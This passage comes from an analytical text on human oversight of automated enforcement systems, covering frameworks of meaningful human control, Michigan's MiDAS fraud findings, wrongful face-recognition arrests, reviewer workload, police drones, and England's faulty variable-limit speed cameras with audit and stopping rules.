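Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one arrangement can give people real control over every weapon, so they use five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At L1 a human selects the target and starts the attack, and at L2 a human chooses from a program's suggestions. At L3 a human approves the attack, at L4 a human supervises and can veto it, and at L5 the system carries out a mission whose conditions people set beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make L1 and L2 the default, allow exceptions only under agreed "if-then" rules, and never accept L5. One exception might be a system that shoots down rockets aimed at an occupied base, where a veto could be enough.

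Their refusal makes sense for killing but is too strict for a robot that reminds a rider to wear a helmet. The method still suits law enforcement. An agency can list every act its system may perform and write down which arrangement applies to each, where, and under what conditions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a different question, which is what makes a person responsible for something a machine did. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they draw two conditions, both of them necessary:

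- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Tracking concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracing allows control to be exercised before the act. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for it because they decided to drink before driving.

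The table applies both accounts to a camera notice and a hypothetical patrol drone that flies over a park after closing time, tells people to leave and reports anyone who stays.

| | Camera notice | Patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Responds to speed and place, but to an emergency only if a reviewer or appeal officer learns of it | Responds to time and place, but to a person hiding from an attacker only if somebody is watching or listening |
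| Tracing | A manager who knows the camera's margin of error and expects to answer for its tickets | A pilot or official who knows what the drone cannot see and expects to answer for its orders |
| Fail-safe | The reviewer, any time before mailing | The pilot, within seconds |
| Accountability | The official who approved the notice | Whoever the log records as in command |
| Moral agency | A person decides to impose the fine | A person decides whether to stop or search anyone |

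The camera does better than the drone on most rows simply because the mail is slow, which gives a reviewer days to act as a fail-safe and an appeal officer weeks. With the drone, whoever does these jobs has to be paying attention at that moment.

Of the two conditions, tracing is easier to fail without noticing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it. Something similar could happen with New York's bus cameras if a vendor's engineers knew that the map lacked some legal parking zones and expected reviewers to catch the mistakes, while the reviewers assumed the map was complete. Someone would have to tell the reviewers about the missing zones, since adding staff on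 either side would not help.

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee good behavior. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, and is guilty because of that control. The conditions also leave open whose reasons the system should track. A speed camera set to maximize revenue may track a treasurer's reasons perfectly but hardly track the legislature's at all.

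### Giving the command in advance

Some military thinkers doubt that a person can control a fast machine while it acts, and propose making the human decision earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) identifies three situations in which continuous control breaks down: the system acts faster than a person can follow, it acts so slowly that nobody stays alert, or too many machines are working at once.

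Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for machines, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients write down which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide. Before deployment, the people in command would work with the system in trials and simulations, slowing down its fast decisions and speeding up its slow ones until they could follow each. They would then authorise a set of future actions in writing and accept responsibility for them. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

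A directive for the park drone might cover one park between 11 pm and 5 am for three months. It could permit a single spoken request to leave, forbid following anyone beyond the gate, require the drone to return if its data link fails, and name the official who signed it.

This is better than having a supervisor watch an uneventful screen all night. A person can think through hard cases calmly in an office, with a lawyer present, and the document ensures that somebody did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close to the act in time. But in response to a similar proposal based on NATO's targeting procedures, they argue that an official procedure alone does not give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. A general would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering, its operators' training and much else.

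Circumstances can also change after someone has signed the directive. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this objection to what they call "boxed autonomy", in which a weapon operates freely within preset limits of target, time and place. Civilians may enter the area after those limits are set. The park drone has the same weakness. If a nearby apartment block caught fire at midnight and the residents ran into the park, the drone would tell them to leave. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such directives.

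The medical comparison is also imperfect, because patients write directives about their own treatment, while an agency's directive governs people who never agreed to it. That is a good reason to publish the agency's directive.

In law enforcement, there is a strong case for using advance command with drones but a weak one for using it with notices. A missile defence system has to act within seconds, whereas a speeding ticket can wait a week. An agency that sends notices under general conditions, without reviewing each case, usually does so to save money, not because it lacks the time.

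### Measuring how much the person decides

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for the human share in a joint decision. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome has probability *p* of happening, its entropy in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when it is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of a case and *Z* the final outcome. For a system that classifies cases and passes them to a person, the human share is

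Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the machine's classification. The share is 0 if the classification fully determines the outcome, since the person then contributes nothing, and 1 if knowing the classification doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

Suppose a machine examines 100 cases and flags 50. A reviewer approves 40 of the flagged cases and cannot add any others.

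- 40 of 100 cases end in a notice, so *H*(*Z*) = 0.971.
- Among flagged cases, 80 percent end in a notice, which gives an entropy of 0.722. Unflagged cases have none. The average is *H*(*Z* | *Y*) = 0.5 × 0.722 = 0.361.
- The reviewer's share is 0.361 ÷ 0.971 = 0.37.

A reviewer who approved all 50 would have a share of 0. The calculation has to include the unflagged cases. The machine's answer is the same for every flagged case, so if only those were counted, a reviewer who rejected just one would have a share of 1.

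Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon whose operator has some independent information and combines it rationally with the machine's. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, provided both weigh mistakes the same way. The share rises if the operator weighs mistakes differently, because the machine's advice then fits the operator's aims less well. Approval and veto can produce the same share, since the person has the same information and the same choice of outcomes in both. That result ignores time pressure and assumes a perfectly rational person, so it does not apply to the ill reviewer's 260 notices.

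The measure captures how much a reviewer changes the outcome, not whether the changes are right. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each of the 50 flagged cases would approve about 25 and score 0.62, well above the careful reviewer's 0.37. A score near zero is a warning that the reviewer may have no real influence, but a high score is weak evidence of good oversight.

More practically, they conclude that people have a large share only when they add something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information. Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of what happens when people add nothing of that kind.

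### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

In October 2013 Michigan began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect unemployment fraud. According to Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the agency wanted to replace a 30-year-old computer system and cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. Each faced a penalty of 400 percent of the amount in question, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds. The agency's own fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

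The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer program decide cases alone in August 2015, and later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the agency, gives the results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
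| Started by the program, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People often quote a worse figure of 93 percent, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported when the state had checked only some of the cases.

Human involvement may have lowered the error rate, but the comparison doesn't show that it halved it, because nobody assigned the cases at random and those that went to an investigator may have been different to begin with. Most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to cheat. They often still owed the money, but being cleared of fraud made an enormous difference to someone facing a penalty of four times the sum. A comparison of wage records cannot show whether a person intended to cheat.

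The 44 percent is the more troubling number, because an investigator could have looked at all of those cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of it. By then reviewers had re-examined 14,454 findings made with some staff involvement and overturned 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a quarter and inferred that the person worked during weeks when they claimed benefits. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and lost the job in February would appear to have been working in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, which resembles the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

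Staff could not catch this error by checking the program's work carefully, because the averaging was the agency's own method. Another 15 percent of the reversals happened because somebody reached the claimant and learned something new. These cases suggest that a useful reviewer has to obtain a fact the program never had, such as a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often slow to supply.

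### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police have arrested the wrong people after face recognition matches, even though an officer decides whether to act on a match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 such arrests in the United States by June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases in March. A lawsuit in Kentucky, a state missing from the ACLU's list, probably brings the total to at least 16. These are minimum figures, because an arrest is counted only if the person finds out about the match and somebody makes it public.

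The ACLU's announcement concerns its client Robert Dillon, a crabber who lives more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police there were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through a face-recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, and the police got a warrant.

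A photo lineup is hardly an independent check on a face-recognition match. When a program searches a huge collection of faces and gets the answer wrong, it tends to return an innocent person who looks like the suspect. An honest witness who sees that person's photograph among those of random strangers will often choose it, so the human check tends to fail in the same cases as the program.

Better evidence was available. The lawsuit alleges that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, that a search of license-plate readers found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant, and that the police kept this from the court. Another man, from North Carolina, spent three months in jail after a wrong match in Jacksonville and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

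Written policy did not prevent these arrests. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) traces the failures to police who treated a list of candidates as probable cause for an arrest instead of a lead to investigate. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud even though, according to his complaint, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had a rule that a match is only a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November, a federal judge let his suit go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

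Before asking for a warrant, the officer should have to name one piece of evidence that would exist even if the program had never run. This standard is more useful than a requirement for human review because a supervisor can check it. A plate reading, a phone record or a receipt would count, but a lineup built around the program's match would not.

### Do people defer to machines?

Governments have often required human oversight without testing whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies requiring such oversight. He found that they rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He adds that promising a human check makes faulty systems easier to adopt and lets vendors and agencies escape blame for what those systems do. Green argues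 that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed form of oversight works, then submit this case to public review.

His proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it is demanding, since small towns rarely test their ticket reviewers with experiments. Still, Michigan could have learned a lot from recalculating a hundred fraud findings by hand.

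Experiments on automation bias give a more mixed picture than Green's conclusion might suggest. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. When other information contradicted a prediction, people were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a Dutch scandal over discriminatory benefit-fraud decisions was fresh in their minds.

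Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course for reviewers might therefore be worse than none if it teaches them what the system does well but not how it fails.

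Neither experiment lasted long enough to test how a tired reviewer handles the thousandth case. Records from real offices come closer to that, but they are harder to interpret. Charette cites an automated system at the US Veterans Administration that gave higher disability ratings than human raters would have approved. Staff later overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million assessments. An accurate system would need few overrides, but this one was known to be generous. Staff may leave a rating alone because they trust the system too much, or because they are busy and changing it means more work. The effect is the same, but the two problems need different remedies.

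### How much time a review needs

In the camera office example, 995 of the 5,745 notices each month are wrong. Checking them all at 30 seconds each takes about 48 hours. If the reviewer removes 80 percent of the wrong notices and mistakenly removes 2 percent of the correct ones, 199 wrong notices and 4,655 correct ones remain. The share of wrong notices falls from 17 percent to about 4 percent.

The table varies the time. The removal rates are invented, but they follow the reasonable assumption that people who hurry miss more.

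| Time per notice | Hours a month | False notices removed | True notices removed | Share of mailed notices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 seconds | 5 | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| 10 seconds | 16 | 40% | 1% | 11% |
| 30 seconds | 48 | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| 4.5 minutes | 431 | 95% | 1% | 1% |

When a reviewer spends three seconds on each notice, the review is a formality, although the agency can still truthfully say that a person looks at every one. The last row is roughly the pace of Steve Silva, the Modesto officer, assuming the few hours he spent on his 40 cases each day came to three. An agency would need almost three full-time reviewers to work at that pace. The extra accuracy is probably not worth their salaries for a $50 fine, but it certainly is for Michigan's fraud findings.

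Review time usually falls to a few seconds as a side effect, when an agency adds cameras or lowers a threshold without adding staff. If the notices in this example rose twelvefold, as violations did when Chicago lowered its threshold, and the office still had 48 hours a month for review, reviewers would have 2.5 seconds for each notice. An agency that changes its threshold should therefore state how many staff the reviews will need.

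More time doesn't help a reviewer who cannot see the mistake. Suppose that half of the 995 wrong notices came from an incomplete parking map, and the reviewer used the same map. A reviewer who caught 80 percent of the other errors would still approve 597 wrong notices, and 11 percent of the notices mailed would be wrong however long the reviewer spent. Giving the reviewer a current map would help more than adding a second reviewer.

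Review also catches fewer errors per hour when the machine improves. If the false-positive rate fell to a tenth, about 100 of 4,850 notices would be wrong. The same reviewer would now remove 80 wrong notices and 95 correct ones, and would spend half an hour on each error caught, up from less than four minutes. The agency might still think this worthwhile, because a false accusation is worse than a missed fine. It could also move some of those hours to appeals.

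A reviewer's rejection rate gives a manager a quick first indication of whether the reviewer is really checking cases. If an audit suggests that 17 percent of flagged cases are wrong and a reviewer rejects 2 percent, that reviewer is catching at most an eighth of the errors. ResQu scores are less helpful for this. The 30-second reviewer scores only 0.08, although they remove most of the false notices. A reviewer who tossed a coin would score 0.20 and leave the share of wrong notices at 17 percent.

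Planted errors make a better test. The manager adds notices known to be wrong to the reviewer's queue, marked in the software so they can never be mailed, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer catches 40 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. The planted cases should include the kinds of errors that have caused trouble elsewhere, such as a legal parking space missing from the map. They also give the reviewer something to find, which helps them stay attentive when real errors are rare.

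### One pilot and several drones

Time is a bigger problem with police drones, because decisions about a drone in flight can't wait in a queue for days. Departments still have an obvious reason to give one pilot several drones, since each hour of a pilot's time costs money and much of a flight is just travel to the scene.

A simple limit on the number is the share of time that each drone needs. If every drone needs the pilot's full attention for 15 percent of its flight, one pilot could in theory manage six, since 6 × 15 percent is 90 percent. But the drones will not take turns. If their needs arise independently, the chance that at least two of *n* drones need the pilot at the same moment is

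1 − 0.85ⁿ − *n* × 0.15 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹

| Drones in the air | Average demand on the pilot | Chance that two or more need attention at once | Minutes of conflict per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 2% | 1 |
| 4 | 60% | 11% | 7 |
| 6 | 90% | 22% | 13 |

Doubling the number of drones from two to four makes it about five times as common for more than one to need the pilot at once, although the pilot still seems to have plenty of spare time. Real operations will often be worse. A storm or a large crash produces many emergency calls at once, so the drones' needs are not independent, and a drone that has to wait adds to the queue. The pilot also needs a few moments to understand the situation each time it changes.

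Adding drones therefore changes the kind of control as well as its quality. A pilot with one drone can approve each move. With four, the pilot mostly supervises and vetoes, and with a dozen, somebody has already made the real decisions beforehand. An agency that expands a program should disclose when it moves from one kind of control to the next, and should do the preparation that advance command requires. Devitt recommends testing groups of machines in simulation and showing commanders the varied results before they write any guidance. A police department could simulate an evening with three emergencies at once and a failed data link, using the pilots who will do the job.

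Departments can also arrange the work so that drones rarely need a pilot's attention at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can preserve control by changing the surroundings as well as the machine, for instance by separating automated cars from pedestrians with different lanes. A drone could fly itself to the scene along a fixed corridor, keep its camera pointed at the horizon, and wait at a safe height until a pilot is free. It would film, follow or speak to someone only while a pilot was attending to that drone alone. One person could then oversee several flights, but a department that wanted to watch three scenes at once would still have to pay three pilots.

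## Monitoring, stopping and correcting a system in use

Pilots and ticket reviewers deal with one case at a time, but some faults become visible only across thousands of cases. In December 2025, the operator of England's motorways disclosed that some of its speed cameras had been flagging innocent drivers since at least 2021. Each affected camera did this about once every three months, so a person checking individual photographs was unlikely to notice. To find such a fault, an operator has to check a random sample of decisions, watch the totals and keep records that let someone reconstruct each decision. It should also decide before launch what would make it switch the system off.

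### How England's cameras came to apply the wrong limit

National Highways, a state-owned company, varies the speed limit on busy roads by changing electronic signs, and cameras enforce the limit on the signs. A fault caused a delay of around 10 seconds between the signs and the cameras, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. When a sign changed from 40 to 60 mph, the camera could keep using 40 for a few seconds and flag a driver doing a lawful 55, even if it had measured the car's speed correctly. The transport minister Lightwood told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that the fault also caught drivers who had not had time to respond to a new limit.

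National Highways counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras, or 0.04 percent. Fewer people were wrongly penalised, because not every activation led to enforcement. The errors came from 154 cameras in 22 police force areas, an average of about 17 per camera.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The camera upgrade that introduced the fault begins |
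| January 2025 | National Highways first learns of an issue |
| 10 September 2025 | It tells the Department for Transport about a fault on the M5 motorway, after a driver challenged a speeding offence |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police |
| 15–16 December 2025 | National Highways and ministers tell the public |
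| November 2026 | The Home Office withdraws its approval of the cameras |

The January date comes from a review by Tracey Westall, which *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes at length. Westall found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem and blamed failings including wrong assumptions about its cause and scale, limited use of data and a lack of ownership. She is a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate. At the average rate of about 1.5 errors a day, the cameras would have wrongly flagged about 400 more drivers between the first warning and the stop.

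### Going live with records that a stranger can check

An operator should treat the first live weeks as the last stage of testing. On the first day, staff confirm that the installed program is the version they tested, and drive a car past the sensor at known speeds. They start with a few sites and hold each notice for several days, so that they can withdraw a mistaken one before anyone receives it. They compare the number of notices with the forecast from shadow running. A major upgrade needs the same treatment, since the fault in England began with an upgrade.

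From that day on, the system should record every decision. The table lists what the record would contain for a variable-limit camera.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input | The measured speed, the photographs, the camera's last calibration, and the displayed limit taken from the sign's own log |
| Rule version | The speed-limit order in force and the exact version of the program |
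| Settings | The tolerance, and any grace period after a change of limit |
| Output | A notice, a warning or no action, with the calculation behind it |
| Reviewer | Who checked the case, what they could see, what they decided and why |
| Time | When the car passed, when the sign last changed, when the reviewer decided and when the notice went out, all from synchronised clocks |

The sign's log is essential because an auditor can find the ten-second gap only by comparing the camera with a second source. If the record took the limit from the camera, it would show a driver doing 55 mph in a 40 mph zone, and the notice would appear correct.

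The operator can test the records by giving twenty of them, with the written rule, to someone outside the agency, who works out each result by hand. If that person has to ask the agency for a missing fact, the record is incomplete. For a language-model agent, the record also has to include the messages it sent and the files it changed, because running the same model again may produce a different result. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes American benefits systems that lacked audit trails, which made their decisions hard to challenge.

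Nobody should be able to edit a record unnoticed. One way to prevent this is to give each record a short code computed from its contents and the previous record's code. Changing an old record then changes every later code, so an outside auditor who receives the latest code each day can detect the change.

The agency should keep these records for as long as it might have to correct a mistake; National Highways had to search back to 2019. But a permanent file on every passing car would itself be a surveillance system, so the agency should keep full records only of flagged cases and a small random sample of the rest, and delete the sample after the audit.

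### Auditing a random sample

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of last month's notices at random, rechecks each and finds no errors. The auditor can then be about 95 percent confident that the month's error rate was at most 1 percent. As in testing before launch, this upper limit is three divided by the number of cases checked. If the error rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct notices would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

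Now suppose the auditor finds 5 errors. The observed rate, *p*, is 5 ÷ 300 = 1.67 percent, but the true rate could be well above or below that. With a sample size of *n* = 300 and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, Wilson's formula gives the range:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

= (0.0231 ± 0.0158) ÷ 1.0128

= 0.7% to 3.8%

An office that mails 5,000 notices a month would therefore send between 36 and 192 wrong ones each month. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range of 0.2 to 3.1 percent, but it is too optimistic when errors are few.

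An auditor who sampled 300 cases would probably have missed the English fault. At an error rate of 0.04 percent, a sample of that size has a 12 percent chance of including at least one wrong activation. The auditor would need about 6,800 cases to raise that chance to 95 percent.

A better method is to sample extra cases where errors are likely. Suppose 1 percent of activations came just after a change of limit, and all the errors were among them. If 4.4 percent of the activations in that group were wrong, a sample of 67 from it would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. An auditor can choose such groups without knowing of any fault, by listing the moments when one system depends on another or when a setting changes. The general sample is still needed to find faults that nobody thought of.

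### Signals of trouble between audits

Sudden changes in volume are the easiest signal to watch. If an office normally issues 260 notices a day and chance alone caused the variation, the standard deviation would be √260, or about 16, and a day with fewer than 212 or more than 308 notices would be rare. Holidays and weather make real traffic vary more, so staff should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. They should also check falls in volume, because a fall may mean a camera has failed.

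Counting cancelled cases by site reveals other faults. In Ireland, the state auditor reported more than 2,700 invalid speeding offences after faults in two cameras (Cunningham 2026, *C&AG*). That is over 1,350 per camera, which ought to stand out in any such count. England had about as many errors, but they were spread over 154 cameras and would hardly have shown up. Sorting the English cases by the time since the last change of speed limit would have grouped them all together.

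Staff should also track how many cases reviewers reject and how many appeals succeed, with the reason for each. A rise in either rate is a good reason to investigate, but a low appeal rate does not prove that the system is accurate. The number of successful appeals by people who did nothing wrong is

wrong notices × share of recipients who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Two invented offices show how misleading the total can be.

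| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong notices | 200 | 20 |
| Wrongly accused people who appeal | 10% | 90% |
| Share of their appeals that succeed | 50% | 100% |
| Successful appeals | 10 | 18 |

Office A makes ten times as many mistakes, but Office B looks worse.

English drivers had good reasons not to appeal. GB News' *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error* reports that police analysis suggested most of those affected went on speed-awareness courses. Drivers who take a course avoid penalty points, so even an innocent driver may prefer one to the risk of going to court. A driver would also struggle to prove what a sign had displayed at a particular second. In *National Highways (formerly Highways England Company Limited)* (2025), issued on the day of Lightwood's statement, the information regulator (the ICO) upheld National Highways' refusal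 to release sign and camera data for one place and time on the A1. The refusal relied on the law-enforcement exemption in freedom-of-information law. There are reasons to keep the general workings of cameras from the public, but they do not justify denying accused drivers the records of their own cases.

A single appeal can still be a valuable clue. The department learned of the fault because one driver on the M5 challenged an offence. Whoever grants an appeal should therefore pass it to an engineer to check whether the same cause could have affected anyone else.

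### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule sets out what triggers a stop, who may order it, what happens to pending cases and what replaces the system. The operator should write it before launch, because once the system is in use, every stop will cost money and embarrass someone.

A simple trigger for stopping the system is five or more errors in the monthly sample of 300. The table shows the chance that this happens in any one month.

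| True error rate | Chance of a stop |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 3% | 95% |

This would suit an operator that can accept an error rate of 0.5 percent but not 3 percent. An agency whose mistakes do more damage, as Michigan's mistaken fraud findings did, needs a stricter trigger and a larger sample.

The rule also needs a trigger for rare errors with a shared cause, since England's cameras would never have reached the threshold of five errors in 300. For example, after any confirmed error that the program could repeat, engineers might have five working days to prove that the error affects only one site. If they could not, every system running the same version would have to stop. Under that rule, National Highways would have had five working days to settle a question that took it months.

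A duty manager should be able to stop the system alone, at any hour, while restarting it should require a senior official and the results of a new test. That authority may not be enough. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, describes how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a passenger jet in 1988, killing 290 people, after an automated radar system identified the jet as an enemy and none of the crew was willing to challenge it. A written rule for when to stop the system helps because the manager can follow it without first having to persuade the system's defenders.

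Once the system stops, the agency should freeze every pending case, including payment deadlines and late fees. It can then recheck the cases or cancel them all. England's police chiefs told the affected forces to cancel every related prosecution in progress, including those the fault had not affected. GB News counted more than 36,000 drivers who were told that their courses were cancelled. There had been 2,650 wrong activations over more than four years, so most of those drivers had probably been speeding. But rechecking takes time and requires records that can separate valid cases from faulty ones. When those records are missing, the agency should cancel every case, even if some guilty drivers avoid a penalty, because innocent drivers would otherwise have to prove what a sign displayed.

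A narrower stop can sometimes preserve most enforcement. In principle, National Highways could have discarded only the activations that came soon after the speed limit changed. That would have worked only if the delay was the sole fault, and later tests cast doubt on that.

Lightwood promised more traffic patrols to replace the cameras and pointed to the mobile and average-speed cameras that police already had. Ministers also kept the stop secret for two months because they feared that drivers would speed if they knew, which is a serious argument on a motorway. But the secrecy left people with wrongful fines or bans unaware that they had grounds to contest them. Lightwood justified the wait by saying that a solution had to be approved and ready first. According to *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026), however, the fix was still not in place ten months after the announcement. An operator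 that wants to delay an announcement should set a date for it that does not depend on the repair.

### Stopping a machine that moves

A program that mails notices is safe when it does nothing. A drone that switches off its motors falls on whoever is below, and a patrol robot that freezes may block a fire exit. Their designers have to choose a safe state for each situation. (Machines that can use force need further limits.)

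A ground robot should have an emergency-stop button that cuts power to its wheels through a separate circuit, because the main software may have failed. Any bystander should be able to press it, but only staff should be able to restart the robot. A drone's emergency stop normally makes it hover and then land at a spot chosen in advance. Cutting the motors is a last resort, to be used only over empty ground.

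A geographic limit, or geofence, is a boundary in the software that the machine must not cross. The drone has to start braking before it reaches the line, at a distance of at least

position error + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A drone flying at 15 metres per second, with a position error of 5 metres, a reaction time of one second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, needs a margin of 5 + 15 + 37.5 = 57.5 metres inside the geofence boundary. At half the speed it needs about 22 metres. The drone also needs a rule for losing its satellite signal, since it can then no longer locate the boundary. A geofence limits only where the drone flies, so a drone hovering just inside a park can still film the gardens next door unless the software also restricts its camera.

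If the data link fails, the drone should first stop all enforcement, including following or speaking to anyone. It can hover briefly in case the link returns, then fly home along a fixed route at a height that clears every building. It needs enough battery for bad weather. A drone 3 kilometres away that flies at 15 metres per second gets home in 200 seconds in still air, but needs about 430 against a headwind of 8 metres per second. If it cannot get home, it should land at the nearest approved spot.

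Orders should also expire. If an order to follow a car lapses after 30 seconds unless the pilot renews it, a broken link ends the pursuit automatically. Before the first patrol, the department should test the drone's response by cutting the link on a windy day, when the drone is at the far end of its route. It should repeat the test with several drones in the air, because a network failure could send them all back to the same dock at once.

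### Repairing the fault and its effects

After a stop, engineers repair the fault, rerun the cases that went wrong along with a large set of ordinary cases, and test everything else that the faulty update changed. In England, this kind of testing uncovered a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade to speed cameras, as the roads minister Justin Madders told Parliament in November 2026. The Home Office then revoked the cameras' type approval, its certification of a model for enforcement, which made them in effect unusable for catching speeding drivers (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*). Eleven months earlier, ministers had announced an approved solution.

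Meanwhile, the operator has to find everyone the fault affected, which it can do by running the corrected rule over all records stored since the day it installed the faulty version. Inviting complaints would find far fewer people, because a driver who paid in 2021 could not have known that the camera and the sign did not match. England took the better approach. *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, the government's guidance, told drivers that they need not do anything and that the authorities would contact those affected. The watchdog Transport Focus (2025) asked for that contact to be quick and for claims to be simple and fair.

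One penalty can increase the next, so refunding a wrong fine is only part of the correction. On the rising scale for New York's bus cameras, three tickets cost $300 and two cost $150. If the first of three was wrong, the city owes the owner $150, not just the first $50. Similarly, three wrong penalty points can turn a later, genuine offence into a driving ban. GB News reports that an "extremely small number" of English drivers lost their licences wrongly. Lightwood expected the police to deal with the most serious cases first.

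The government promised to refund fines and remove points, but drivers have to report any other losses themselves. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords that people with evidence of further costs, such as those from losing a licence, could contact National Highways, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 21st January 2026* (2026). Asking for evidence of these costs is reasonable, because camera logs don't show whether someone lost a job.

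### When only the vendor can see or change the system

All of these steps work only if the operator can read the records and stop the machine. National Highways stopped evidence from going to the police by instructing its supplier, Verra Mobility, which also runs New York's red-light cameras. Verra Mobility complied, but if it had been slow or in dispute with National Highways, the police would have kept receiving the data.

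An operator that relies on its vendor's account of a fault also has trouble judging how serious the fault is. Westall listed a limited strategic understanding of technology among National Highways' failings. Calo and Citron describe a worse case in Arkansas, where an algorithm decided how much home care disabled people received. It cut one amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and its designers and vendors were unable or unwilling to explain it. The agency and its partners had missed errors that the plaintiffs found, and conceded that they often lacked the expertise to detect such errors.

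Even good records can mislead if a vendor can change settings without telling anyone. Suppose the vendor shortens a grace period on Monday and restores it on Friday. An auditor who checks the system on Saturday will find the correct setting and have no explanation for the week's extra notices.

Vendors have a reasonable argument against giving operators full control. An operator that could adjust a certified camera might spoil its evidence, or lower its threshold to raise money from fines. The vendor should therefore make any changes, but only with the operator's written approval, and each change should be recorded in a log that neither can edit. The operator should also receive a complete copy of the system's logs every day, on its own computers.

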